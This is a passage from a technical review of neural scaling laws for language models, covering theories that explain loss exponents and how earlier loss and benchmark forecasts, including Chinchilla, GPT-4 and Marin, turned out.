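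In the simplest version, a network with N parameters divides a d-dimensional cube into N small cubes, each with side s = N^(−1/d), and gives a constant answer in each. The right answer varies across a small cube by an amount proportional to s, so the squared error is proportional to s², or N^(−2/d). Many real networks compute piecewise linear functions, which can match the slope of the right answer as well as its level. Their error is then proportional to s² and their squared error to s⁴, so the loss falls as N^(−4/d). A language model's loss behaves like a squared error when its probabilities are nearly right, so the same exponent should apply.

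The measurable input, d, can be estimated from the distances between each point and its nearest neighbours, because the number of points within a distance r of a given point grows as r^d. Kaplan's size exponent of 0.076 implies that d is about 53.

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, applied the same reasoning to data. With D training examples on the manifold, the distance from a new point to the nearest example shrinks as D^(−1/d), which again gives an exponent proportional to 1/d. They call this regime resolution-limited. In their other regime, variance-limited, a small network trains on far more examples than it has parameters. Its weights end up close to their values under unlimited data, with a random deviation whose variance is proportional to 1/D. The excess loss is proportional to that variance, so the data exponent is 1 regardless of the data.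 By a similar argument, a very wide network trained on a small dataset approaches its infinite-width limit as 1/width, or roughly N^(−1/2).

Another derivation starts from the covariance matrix of the data, which records how much the data vary along each direction. Suppose the variance along the i-th most important direction is i^−(1+a). A model with N features can capture about N directions, and its loss is the variance along the rest:

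Σ i^−(1+a), summed over i > N, ≈ N^−a / a

D training examples are enough to learn roughly D directions, so the loss also falls as D^−a. In 2022, Maloney, Roberts and Sully analysed a solvable model of this kind, in which the network has fixed random features and learns only how to weight them. The exponent a is an input to this account and comes from the spectrum of the covariance matrix. The account is closely related to the geometric one, because Bahri and colleagues show that smooth functions on a d-dimensional manifold typically produce a power-law spectrum with a proportional to 1/d.

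Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that networks learn separate skills, starting with the ones needed most often in text. Suppose the i-th skill is needed with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+a), each missing skill adds the same loss whenever it is needed, and a network can hold a number of skills proportional to N. The loss from the missing skills is then the same sum as before, and falls as N^−a. If a network also needs a minimum number of examples to learn each skill, D tokens are enough for about D^(1/(1+a)) skills, and the loss falls as D^(−a/(1+a)). The arithmetic is the same as for Hutter's memorising learner, but a skill, unlike a stored case, also works on new text.

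Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* derives the exponents from the architecture instead. A network's width, m, is the number of values it uses to represent each token. Language has many more features than that, so the network has to represent them with overlapping directions, which is called superposition. The average squared overlap between random directions in m dimensions is 1/m, so interference between features adds a loss proportional to 1/m. Liu also argues that the network's ℓ layers make similar corrections whose errors average out, which leaves a loss proportional to 1/ℓ. N is about 12m²ℓ, so if depth grows in proportion to width, N grows as m³ and both terms fall as N^(−1/3). Liu separately argues that softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities, makes the loss fall as D^(−1/3) during training.

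Four of these accounts can produce a size exponent close to the one in the corrected Chinchilla fit, which is about 0.35:

| Account | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Manifold | The data have about 11 dimensions |
| Covariance spectrum | The variance along the i-th direction falls as i^−1.35 |
| Skills | The frequency of the i-th skill falls as i^−1.35 |
| Superposition and averaging | Depth grows in proportion to width (this gives 0.33) |

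The first three mechanisms each have an input that can be adjusted to match almost any exponent. For example, if the fit had given an exponent of 0.20, someone could have concluded that the data have 20 dimensions.

### What would count as support

A mechanism gains support if it predicts the exponent from quantities measured without using the loss curve, or if it predicts how the exponent will change when researchers change the data or the architecture. The second kind of evidence comes from an intervention, so it bears directly on causation.

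Sharma and Kaplan ran the first kind of test in the journal version of their work, *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* (2022). They used a randomly initialised network as a "teacher" to label inputs, and trained other networks to imitate it. They varied the dimension of the problem by making the teacher respond to between 2 and 19 input values. They measured d from 12,000 sets of activations in each trained network's last hidden layer, and the size exponent α from the losses. Across these problems, d rose in proportion to 1/α with a slope of 4.08 for one kind of loss and 3.9 for another, against a predicted 4. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, they measured d as 17.0, and 4/α was 17.8.

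The prediction failed for language. Sharma and Kaplan measured d in a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and found it was above 90, whereas the exponent required 53. A dimension of 90 would give an exponent of 0.044 instead of 0.076. They point out that their theory strictly requires only that α be at least 4/d, because a network may be able to model parts of the data separately. As some evidence for this, when they added together two teachers with 3 and 6 inputs, 4/α was 5.8, close to the larger number, although the measured dimension of the whole was 7.9. But under this weaker requirement, a measured d of 90 is compatible with any exponent above 0.044, so the language result gives the theory very little support.

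The measured value of d also depends on which activations are chosen. Using tokens from a single passage instead of many passages gave a dimension of about 7. Activations from GPT-2's first attention layer gave between 50 and 80, which would have matched the predicted value fairly well. Sharma and Kaplan did not count this as a success because the first layer does not hold the information the network uses for its final prediction.

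The exponent that a theory has to match is also uncertain. Kaplan's 0.076 came from a formula without a floor. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov refitted six models from the public Pythia family, and including a floor nearly doubled the exponent. A theory that predicted exactly 0.076 would therefore probably be predicting too small an exponent.

Bahri and colleagues tested how the exponent responds to changes in the data. They merged the categories of a 100-category photograph dataset into broader ones, which changes the task but not the images, and the data exponent did not visibly change. Adding random noise to the images had a strong effect on it. Both results are consistent with the shape of the input data setting the exponent. The numerical match was weaker, since the relation between the exponent and 4/d was unclear on real images. Their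 variance-limited prediction matched better, with exponents close to 1 for many combinations of dataset, architecture and loss. That prediction has no adjustable input, so it could easily have failed, but it applies to conditions far from those in which developers train language models.

The skills account can be tested without a list of skills, because the simple version above predicts a data exponent of α/(1 + α). With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, α is 0.34, so the predicted exponent is 0.25, close to their fitted value of 0.28. With the corrected constants, the prediction is 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.37, with a standard error of 0.02. This counts against the simple version, though a more elaborate one might allow for the difference. Testing the account directly would require measuring how often text requires each skill, and researchers have no agreed way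 to divide language into skills.

### Power laws from data without them

In many of these accounts, the power law in the loss follows from a power law in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues asked whether the data need to have a power law. They generated sequences from random walks on a graph, a set of nodes joined by links. Each node is a token, and the next token is a randomly chosen neighbour of the current one. Their main graph had 8,192 nodes and about 53,000 links placed at random, so nearly all nodes had a similar number of neighbours. Neither the node frequencies nor the probabilities of moving between nodes follow a power law, and the correlation between tokens falls exponentially with the distance between them.

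Two-layer transformers trained to predict the next node still had losses that followed power laws above a floor. The exponent averaged 1.03 for model size (N) and 0.75 for dataset size (D). The best exponential curves had about 7 times the squared error of the power law when N varied and 24 times when D varied. An exponential is only one alternative, so these fits don't rule out other curved formulas. But they show that a good power-law fit to the loss is not evidence of a power law in the data.

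The experiment doesn't show what produced these curves. Tokens on a random graph have no obvious manifold, and no node's transitions are much rarer than another's, so the geometric and skills accounts don't seem to apply. Counting how often each node follows another would give an excess loss proportional to 1/D, as in the variance-limited regime. The transformers learned more slowly, with an exponent of 0.75 on this graph and 0.68 on a smaller one with about 1,000 nodes. Barkeshli and colleagues have no formula that predicts either number.

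They then moved from random graphs towards real language in steps. Their simplest text came from a bigram model, in which the probability of each token depends only on the one before it. They estimated these probabilities from 10 billion tokens of educational web pages and discarded pairs that occurred five times or fewer, which left about 33 million pairs. The next two texts came from a one-layer and a two-layer transformer trained on the same pages, and the last was the pages themselves. They trained two-layer transformers on each of the four texts, with the same context length and batch size.

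| Training text | Estimated entropy, nats per token | Size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram model | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| One-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web pages | 3.18 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The entropies are rough estimates because they are the lowest floors in the fits. Almost all of the change in the size exponent happens between the bigram text and the rest, although Barkeshli and colleagues describe the exponent as changing steadily with the complexity of the text. The other three values differ by no more than 0.05, which is less than the exponents in each set varied with the amount of data. Text from a four-layer transformer gave almost the same results as text from a two-layer one, possibly because a network with only two layers could not distinguish them.

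This is an intervention on the data, and it shows that the kind of text can change the size exponent by a factor of two. It doesn't test a mechanism in the stricter sense, because nobody predicted either exponent (0.98 or 0.50) in advance from a property of the text.

### Exponents predicted from the statistics of text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, made such a prediction for the data exponent of language models. They say their theory is the first to predict a scaling exponent for a modern language model trained on natural language.

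One theory is that more data lets a network use words further back in the text. A model that has seen little text can learn that "of" often precedes "the", but it needs much more to learn how a word affects another word thirty tokens later, because the correlation is weak. The theory needs two measurements.

The first is how quickly correlations weaken with distance. For every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, one counts how often they occur n positions apart and subtracts the number expected by chance. The largest singular value of the resulting matrix measures the strongest correlation at that distance and falls as n^−c.

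The second is how much the extra context helps. Let H_n be the average uncertainty about the next token, in nats, for an ideal predictor that sees the previous n tokens. As n grows, H_n falls towards a limit H_∞, and the gap H_n − H_∞ shrinks as n^−g.

The exponent follows in three steps.

1. In a sample of D tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is proportional to D^(−1/2). A correlation at distance n stands out from the noise only if n^−c is larger than that.
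2. The network can therefore use context up to a horizon n*, which grows as D^(1/(2c)).
3. If the network makes good use of everything within the horizon, its loss is close to the ideal loss at that distance. The excess over H_∞ is proportional to n*^−g, or D^(−g/(2c)).

Cagnetta and colleagues tested this on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style networks on samples of different sizes, and checked that larger networks did not lower the loss. For the GPT-2-style networks, they fitted the slope of loss against D to the smallest samples, then added larger samples to the fit one at a time.

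| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Decay of correlations, c | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Decay of uncertainty, g | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Predicted data exponent, g/(2c) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured, five smallest samples (95% interval) | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured, all samples in the fit (95% interval) | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

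The prediction is close for both collections and correctly gives TinyStories the steeper curve. Nobody adjusted c or g to match the slope, so the prediction could have been wrong in either respect. Its success is therefore much better evidence for a mechanism than a good fit would be.

The theory also predicts that a network's loss on tokens with n tokens of context should follow the same curve for every n, after dividing D by n^(2c) and multiplying the loss by n^g. For GPT-2-style networks on both collections, the curves for different n nearly coincided. The fit was worse for LLaMA-style networks trained on TinyStories, whose curves lined up best with c near 0.65, well below the measured 0.88. A c of 0.65 would predict a data exponent of 0.25, but the slope was still compatible with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

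The inputs are not completely independent of training. Raw counts give c, but there are far too many possible contexts to calculate H_n by counting, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated g from the losses of trained networks at different context lengths, using the largest sample. They did not use how loss falls with D. Different architectures gave similar values of g, which suggests that g is mostly a property of the text. For WikiText, however, the central value of g uses only the first three context lengths, and the value of c uses only distances of up to 32 tokens, because the correlations fall at a different rate beyond that.

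A larger concern is that the theory describes the excess loss above H_∞, while the measured slopes come from straight lines fitted to the total loss. The fit for g also has no floor. Including one would make both exponents steeper, and it isn't obvious that they would still agree. A floor might partly explain why the measured exponent for TinyStories falls as larger samples enter the fit, although the theory also predicts a slowdown when the horizon approaches the longest context the network can use.

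In the random-graph experiments, the loss fell as a power law even though a longer horizon brings no benefit, because the current node of a random walk contains everything useful for predicting the next one. At least one other process must therefore be able to produce such curves, even if a growing horizon explains the ones in natural text. The bigram text also has no useful context beyond one token, yet its data exponent was close to that of the web pages. If the horizon sets the exponent for real text, that similarity is a coincidence. The two sets of experiments differ in too many ways, including whether the fits had a floor, to settle the matter.

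### Does the exponent belong to the data?

If the data alone set the exponent, a better architecture can lower the loss curve but can't make the reducible loss fall faster with scale. If the architecture sets it, a new design could change how much later increases in compute reduce the loss. Liu's account implies that the reducible loss currently falls as C^(−1/6), and his most optimistic estimate for future architectures is C^(−1/2). Ten times as much compute leaves 68 per cent of the reducible loss under the first exponent and 32 per cent under the second.

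Some researchers attribute the exponent to the data's covariance spectrum. In natural text and images, a few large patterns account for most of the variation, and the rest is almost endless finer detail. Training picks up the large patterns first, and a larger network or a longer run learns more of the detail. Any sufficiently flexible architecture should then give roughly the same exponent. Linear networks provably learn in this order, but it is a hypothesis that language models do too. There is some evidence for it. Sharma and Kaplan cite Kaplan's finding that transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, had very similar size exponents and differed mainly by a constant factor.

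A more careful version of this view is that the data control the exponent only when nothing else limits training. The objective has to reward ever better prediction, the architecture has to remain stable as it grows, and the optimiser has to keep making progress. This version is more plausible, since a badly trained network won't follow the ideal curve, but it is also harder to test. If two architectures have different exponents, a defender can always say that the worse one had a bottleneck. The claim is testable only if the bottleneck can be identified without looking at the exponent, for example by showing that the gradients become unstable as the network grows.

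Liu argues the opposite, that the exponents barely depend on power laws in the data. His main evidence is a fit to the roughly 200 Hoffmann runs with the lowest losses, using separate terms for width, depth and data. The fitted exponents were 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data, against theoretical values of 1, 1 and 1/3.

The width result is impressive. The depth result is less so, because the theory originally allowed an exponent of either 3 or 1, and Liu used this fit to choose between them. The data exponent is about three standard errors from 1/3. Liu attributes the gap to differences in learning rate between the runs, and reports values close to 1/3 for Pythia models after accounting for this. The formula has seven fitted constants, and width and depth usually grow together in a ladder, so their effects are hard to separate.

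Barkeshli's experiments are difficult to reconcile with a purely architectural explanation, since changing only the text moved the size exponent from 0.98 to about 0.5. Liu limits some of his claims to text in which the next token is fairly predictable, and bigram text does not meet that condition. But his prediction for width also fits poorly with results on ordinary text. In one set of runs on web pages, every network had two layers, so only the width changed. The number of parameters in the table of token vectors grows in proportion to width, and the number in the layers grows with its square. A loss that falls as 1/width should therefore give a size exponent between 0.5 and 1, but Barkeshli and colleagues measured 0.35. This result is evidence against Liu's law but not decisive, because some of the networks were narrow and he expects the law to hold only at large widths.

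The same experiments suggest that the training set-up may also affect the exponent. The exponent of 0.35 came from networks with the standard rules for initial weights and learning rates. Barkeshli and colleagues got about 0.5 on the same kind of text when they used another set of rules, called maximal update parameterisation. They also changed the context length and batch size, so the new rules may not be responsible for the whole difference.

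Cagnetta and colleagues give the most precise account of how data and architecture could both affect the exponent. Their exponent, g/(2c), depends only on the text, but it applies only to networks that learn to use the context within the horizon quickly enough. For slower networks, the speed of that learning sets the exponent. They tested this condition on a GPT-2-style network, and for contexts of up to 12 tokens the loss approached its limit faster than the theory required. They expect shallow networks and methods with fixed features to fail the condition. On some artificial languages, convolutional networks (which apply the same small filter at every position) learn faster than the theory's limit because their design matches the structure of the data. On this account, several architectures can share an exponent that doesn't hold for every architecture.

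A direct test would be to train several architectures on several kinds of text, using the same fitting method and including a floor in every fit. If the data determines the exponent, the exponent should vary with the kind of text but not with the architecture. Existing studies cover some of these combinations, but they use different fitting methods and different ranges of N and D, so their exponents can't be compared directly.

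### A falling loss and useful abilities

Even a correct explanation of the curve might not explain why language models are useful. Maloney's model produces scaling laws with random features, so it learns no representations. It requires only that the data have the right covariance spectrum, which depends only on how pairs of variables are related. If meaningless data were generated with the same spectrum as natural text, the model would get steadily better at predicting it without acquiring any ability that a person would recognise. Some people conclude that pairwise statistics explain the loss curve and that abilities must come from other structure in the data.

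The random-graph experiments support half of this conclusion. Their loss curves are about as regular as those for language, yet the networks learned only a table of which nodes follow which. Like Hutter's memorising learner, the experiments show that a smooth power law is no evidence that a network is learning grammar, facts or reasoning.

The claim that pairwise statistics are enough to explain the curve is weaker. Maloney's result is for a linear model with fixed features, and language models learn their features during training. In Cagnetta's theory, correlations between pairs of tokens determine how far back the network can use context, but the benefit of using more context depends on g. g measures how much the previous n tokens together reveal about the next one, and pairwise correlations do not determine it. Two texts with identical pairwise correlations could have different values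 of g and therefore different data exponents. If Cagnetta's theory is right, a language model's loss curve reflects some structure beyond pairs.

### The distance to a generative model of loss

A mechanistic generative model of language-model loss would predict the loss of a new run from measurements of the text, the architecture and the training recipe. None of these theories comes close. Cagnetta's theory, which has the best evidence for language, predicts only one constant in the Chinchilla form, β, and only when the network is large enough and training long enough that data alone limit the loss. E, A, B and α would still have to come from fitted runs. Liu's theory gives values for both exponents, α and β, but the coefficients A and B and the floor E would still have to be fitted.

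The exponent is useful even on its own, though the uncertainty grows quickly the further the curve is extrapolated. On WikiText, the predicted exponent of 0.141 ± 0.025 means that a thousand times more data would leave between 32 and 45 per cent of the reducible loss. Converting that to a total loss in nats also requires the irreducible loss, which the theory does not predict.

Cagnetta and colleagues tested their theory at horizons of a few tens of tokens. Developers now train on trillions of tokens with context windows of more than 100,000. With the value of c for WikiText, a hundred-thousand-fold increase in data would lengthen the horizon about 450 times, to roughly ten thousand tokens. But that value of c describes correlations in WikiText only up to around 32 tokens. Applying the theory to a frontier model would therefore require measuring c and g at much longer distances and checking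 that both still follow power laws there.

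## How earlier extrapolations turned out

No theory yet predicts the loss of a large language model without fitted runs, so anyone judging a new forecast has to rely partly on how earlier ones turned out. When a forecast was made matters as well as its error. A team that commits to a number before its large run can't adjust the formula to match the result. In a back-test, the large run already exists and the analyst leaves it out of the fit. Back-tests are useful, but readers can't see how many formulas or selections of small runs the analyst tried first.

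### Forecasts of final loss

OpenAI published a forecast of GPT-4's loss in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues predicted two larger runs from very small ones in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* (2025). Marin, an open project for training language models, forecast the largest run in its Delphi suite and reports the result in the model card for *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*.

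| Target run | Compute compared with the fitted runs | When the forecasters fixed the prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4 | At least 10,000 times the largest | Shortly after the run began, using no partial results | "High accuracy", with no figure |
| Gadre and colleagues: 1.4 billion parameters, 900 billion tokens | About 300 times the total | Back-test | Described as accurate |
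| Gadre and colleagues: 6.9 billion parameters, 138 billion tokens | About 240 times the total, by the 6ND rule | Back-test | Described as accurate |
| Marin: 25 billion parameters, 600 billion tokens | About 300 times | Before the run | Within 0.2 per cent |

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss on a collection of the company's own code, which was not in the training text, by fitting a power law with a floor, L(C) = aC^b + c, to smaller models trained by the same methods. OpenAI's plot shows GPT-4 close to the fitted line, but the company disclosed neither the constants nor the model's size and data. To obtain the constants, *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) had to recover the points by running circle detection on the published figure. The points span about ten orders of magnitude in compute, according to that study. An outsider can see that the forecast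 was good but can't repeat the fit or check how much the result depended on the choice of formula.

Gadre and colleagues released all their results. They were interested in over-training, the practice of training a small model on far more tokens than would give the lowest loss for the compute, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. They assumed that α and β in the Chinchilla form are equal and rewrote it in terms of compute and the ratio M = D/N:

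L = E + (a·M^γ + b·M^(−γ)) · C^(−γ), where γ = α/2

The four constants were estimated from five runs. Four runs trained networks of 11 million to 411 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, and the fifth trained the smallest network on 320 tokens per parameter. A close fit to five runs is very weak evidence for a curve with four constants, so the useful evidence is how well the curve predicted the larger runs.

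The 1.4-billion-parameter run is the better test of the two, because its ratio of 640 tokens per parameter was twice the highest in the fit, and Gadre and colleagues did no tuning at that ratio. They had tuned the 6.9-billion-parameter configuration at 20 tokens per parameter, on a different mixture of text. The result still stands, but the forecast was not blind, because they had noticed, while choosing their small configurations from 435 trial models, that the trend through those models extended to the larger ones.

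Marin's forecast is the most informative of these because Marin committed to it in advance and its error was measured. The corrected Chinchilla constants give a rough sense of how small that 0.2 per cent error is. They imply that, at 20 tokens per parameter, increasing compute 300-fold to 10^23 operations lowers the loss from about 2.41 to 2.03 nats. An error of 0.2 per cent is then 0.004 nats, or about 1 per cent of the improvement, while an error of 5 per cent would be 0.10 nats, or more than a quarter of it.

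Few laboratories publish comparisons of this kind. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it hoped registering predictions before large runs would become a common goal in the field, but the clearest recent examples come from Marin, an open project, rather than from the companies with the largest models. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes another of Marin's forecasts, for a mixture-of-experts network, which uses only some of its weights on each token (here 16 billion of 129 billion). The run reportedly reached a lower loss than the 2.252 Marin had registered, which is a good result for the model but still an error in the forecast.

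Back-tests by other groups have had mixed results. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) tested a law for repeated text on networks 2 to 20 times larger than those used to fit it, with up to 64 passes over the data, and reports that it extrapolated well. The law lets R*, the constant that sets how quickly repeated text loses its value, vary with N and D. In leave-one-out tests, holding R* fixed, as Muennighoff and colleagues did, raised the error by about 40 per cent. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) used the Chinchilla form as a baseline and found that it predicted too high a loss at about 1.07 billion parameters, the largest size tested. Bryant and Liu had found an error in the same direction on Farseer's runs.

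### Kaplan's rule and the test of Chinchilla

Kaplan's 2020 study led to the most expensive known mistake in this field, which concerned how to divide compute between model size (N) and training data (D). But its loss forecast held up rather well. Later in 2020, Brown and colleagues reported that the power law in compute had continued for another two orders of magnitude, up to GPT-3, with only small deviations.

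Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best network size grows as C^0.73, and Hoffmann and colleagues concluded in 2022 that it grows as about C^0.5. The gap widens quickly:

| Increase in compute | N and D under Kaplan's rule | N and D under Hoffmann's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 29 and 3.5 times | 10 and 10 times |
| 10,000 times | 832 and 12 times | 100 and 100 times |

Developers who followed the first rule trained very large networks on little text for their size. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two tokens per parameter. Gopher was trained on about one token per parameter.

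The allocation rule had looked well supported. Kaplan and colleagues measured the exponent from their runs and also derived a value of 0.71 from their formula for loss as a function of network size and training steps. The two values agreed to within a few per cent. But the formula's constants came from networks trained with the same recipe, so any distortion in the recipe would affect both values. They also warned that their laws would contradict each other far beyond the sizes they studied, where their curve for efficient use of compute predicted a lower loss than was possible under their curve for data. The warning was sensible, but the mistake in the allocation rule had a different cause.

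Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, which was about 200 times the largest of the nine fixed budgets in their earlier experiments. Before the run, they chose a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times its data, so they were predicting that the smaller network would be better. The smaller network did perform better, as the introductory text *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts.

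The forecast that Chinchilla would outperform Gopher was correct, but it predicted a ranking, so it has no percentage error. One comparison at one budget shows that Gopher was too large for its data but can't distinguish an exponent of 0.50 from one of 0.55. Chinchilla also used a different version of the optimiser, so the comparison didn't isolate the effect of changing model size (N) and training data (D). Confidence in the exponent has to come from the ladder of smaller training runs. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) lists the doubts that others have raised about those results: wide confidence intervals, disagreement between Hoffmann's three methods, and conflicts with other scaling laws.

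For Llama 3, Meta extrapolated from training runs of at most 10^22 operations to a budget of 3.8 × 10^25, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The fitted curve predicted that the best model for that budget would have 402 billion parameters and train on 16.55 trillion tokens. Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters on slightly less data. It trained no model of another size at that budget, so the model's success doesn't show that the predicted size was the best.

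### Why the two exponents differed

Two studies in 2024 explained Kaplan's exponent. One of them, Pearce and Song's *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attributed much of the gap between Kaplan's exponent and Chinchilla's to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters, combined with the small size of their networks.

The effect is easy to reproduce with two hypothetical networks that share Kaplan's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. One has 4 layers of width 128, and the other has 24 layers of width 1,024.

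| | Small network | Large network | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the layers | 0.8 million | 302 million | 384 |
| Parameters in the token table | 6.4 million | 51 million | 8 |
| Total | 7.2 million | 353 million | 49 |

Counting all parameters gives a 49-fold increase in model size, while leaving out the token embedding table, as Kaplan did, gives a 384-fold increase. Kaplan's count therefore produces a steeper slope when size is plotted against compute. In networks with many billions of parameters, the table is a small part of the total and the two counts nearly agree, so the steeper slope comes from the smaller models. Pearce and Song simulated Hoffmann's study using Kaplan's counting method and range of sizes, and obtained an exponent close to Kaplan's.

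In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result by training networks, then corrected the method step by step until the exponent agreed with Hoffmann's. They found that the discrepancy came from two aspects of the training as well as from the counting.

One cause was warm-up, the period at the start of a run when the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan's standard warm-up lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every network size. A network of 10 million parameters needs only 200 million tokens to reach 20 tokens per parameter, so a run of that length would end long before the warm-up did. With a given small compute budget, a larger network trains for fewer steps, so warm-up takes up more of its run. This makes very small networks look best at small budgets. At large budgets, warm-up hardly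 matters and the estimated best size is about right, so the line fitted across all budgets is too steep.

The other cause was tuning. Small networks need different optimiser settings from large ones, so using the same settings for all of them worsens results at some sizes more than others. Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the failure to match the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. Porian and colleagues found that careful matching was not essential to recovering Hoffmann's exponent, so Hoffmann's explanation of why the earlier rule was wrong was itself partly wrong.

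The counting and the training choices may each explain a large part of the gap, and their shares depend on which is corrected first. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), however, found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that counting made little difference, compared with tuning, to how well a law extrapolated. But they were judging predictions of loss, and a formula can predict loss acceptably while giving a biased rule for dividing compute.

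Kaplan's exponent depended partly on the training recipe. The fitted line may have accurately described the networks in the study, which all had the same long warm-up and similar settings. People went wrong when they treated it as a fact about transformers and text and used it to choose the size of networks trained in other ways. They could not have found the problem in the residuals, because the shared settings hurt every run. Finding it required a comparison with a different recipe, which a second team provided two years later.

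### A clean line that misses the next model

A blog post by Luke Metz, then at Google, shows the same kind of failure on a scale small enough to investigate fully. In *On the Difficulty of Extrapolation with NN Scaling*, he trained simple networks with three hidden layers to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. He chose a learning rate of 0.0003 using networks 64, 128 and 256 units wide, then kept it fixed, along with the number of training steps, as he widened the network. Eight networks covering more than two factors of ten in width lay close to the line

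loss = 7.0 − 0.275 · log(width)

He then trained a network a little over ten times wider than the largest of the eight. Its loss was far above the line.

To find out why, he trained networks of 12 widths at 12 learning rates each, with three runs per combination, for 432 runs in total. Wider networks needed smaller learning rates. Adam, the optimiser he used, moves each weight by an amount that depends mainly on the learning rate. A wider layer adds up more weights, so the same learning rate changes its output more. The original learning rate had been good enough for the eight fitted networks but was much too high for the next one. With a smaller learning rate, the wide network came close to the original prediction.

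The written formula also isn't a power law. It makes the loss a straight line in the logarithm of width, so it would eventually predict a negative loss. Over a hundredfold range, it is hard to distinguish from a power law. The fact that eight points fell on a straight line had therefore established little, though the choice of curve did not cause the prediction error.

Metz considers defending the law by reading it as a prediction of the best loss a well-tuned network can reach. If a run ends above the line, then something in the training recipe needs fixing. Engineers find this reading useful, and it was correct in his example, but it makes the law hard to test because a forecaster can blame any miss on tuning. The law becomes testable again if the forecaster says beforehand how much tuning the large run will get and accepts the result. Metz could show that tuning was at fault because he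 could afford 432 runs, which nobody can do for a model that costs tens of millions of dollars to train once.

### Forecasts of task performance

The record for task performance is more uneven than the one for loss, even within the GPT-4 report.

Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered predictions of its results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. In the formula, the average of −log(pass rate) falls as a power of compute. OpenAI fitted it to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. Its plot shows the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI says the predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except for the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted. The method needs problems that every model used in the fit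 solves at least once in many attempts, so it can't forecast an ability that small models lack entirely.

On another task, Hindsight Neglect, the trend reversed. In this task, a model must judge whether a decision was sensible when someone made it, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, so a smooth curve through their scores would have predicted a poor result for GPT-4. Instead, GPT-4 did much better than all of them.

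*Retrospective on GPT predictions after the release of GPT 4*, a LessWrong post by an outsider, compares its author's earlier predictions with the published results. The author had estimated GPT-4's loss and converted it to a predicted score of 79.4 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent. The author was right that it would beat the previous record of 75.2 per cent, but expected less than half the actual improvement.

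Meta predicted Llama 3's benchmark scores in two steps. It first fitted the model's loss on the correct answers as a function of training compute, then fitted accuracy as a function of that loss. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the forecast slightly underestimated the largest model's score. The second step also included the older Llama 2 models, which had used much more compute than the models in the first step, so the fit from loss to accuracy didn't have to be extrapolated as far as the fit from compute to loss. Meta published the forecast and the outcome together, so readers can't verify that the forecast came first.

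Gadre and colleagues fitted the average error rate over 17 tasks as a function of loss, and predicted it to within 1 percentage point for the 6.9-billion-parameter model using a twentieth of that model's compute. They started with 46 tasks and kept those on which at least one network of 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance. This is a reasonable way to remove noise, but it also removes tasks on which small models show no ability, and people most want to forecast those.

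Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to all 46. They asked whether each task's score followed a straight line once they had transformed the loss in a standard way, and found that 18 did, or 39 per cent. They sorted the other 28 into five classes:

- inverse, where the score gets worse as the loss improves
- nonmonotonic, where the score changes direction
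- noisy, where the score improves but scatters widely
- trendless, where no relation is visible
- breakthrough, where the score stays low and then climbs steeply, as in an S-shaped curve

The 39 per cent is the share of tasks that fit one kind of curve in one collection of fairly small models. A breakthrough task might be predictable with an S-shaped formula if the data include the start of the climb. A task that looks trendless among small models may show a trend in larger ones, but neither point helps a forecaster who has only the small models.

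Lourie and colleagues' finding that the trends depend on details of measurement is harder to explain away. At equal loss on text from C4, a collection of web pages, networks trained on C4 looked worse on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, than networks trained on another collection, RedPajama. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on computer code instead, the order reversed. They also compared Gadre's results with those of another group on ten shared tasks. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction in Gadre's results but followed a clean trend in the other group's, where the questions had a different number of answer choices. BoolQ appeared trendless in the other group's results, but only because those models covered too narrow a range of loss. Lourie and colleagues had to leave out one task because a version of the testing software marked wrong answers as correct.

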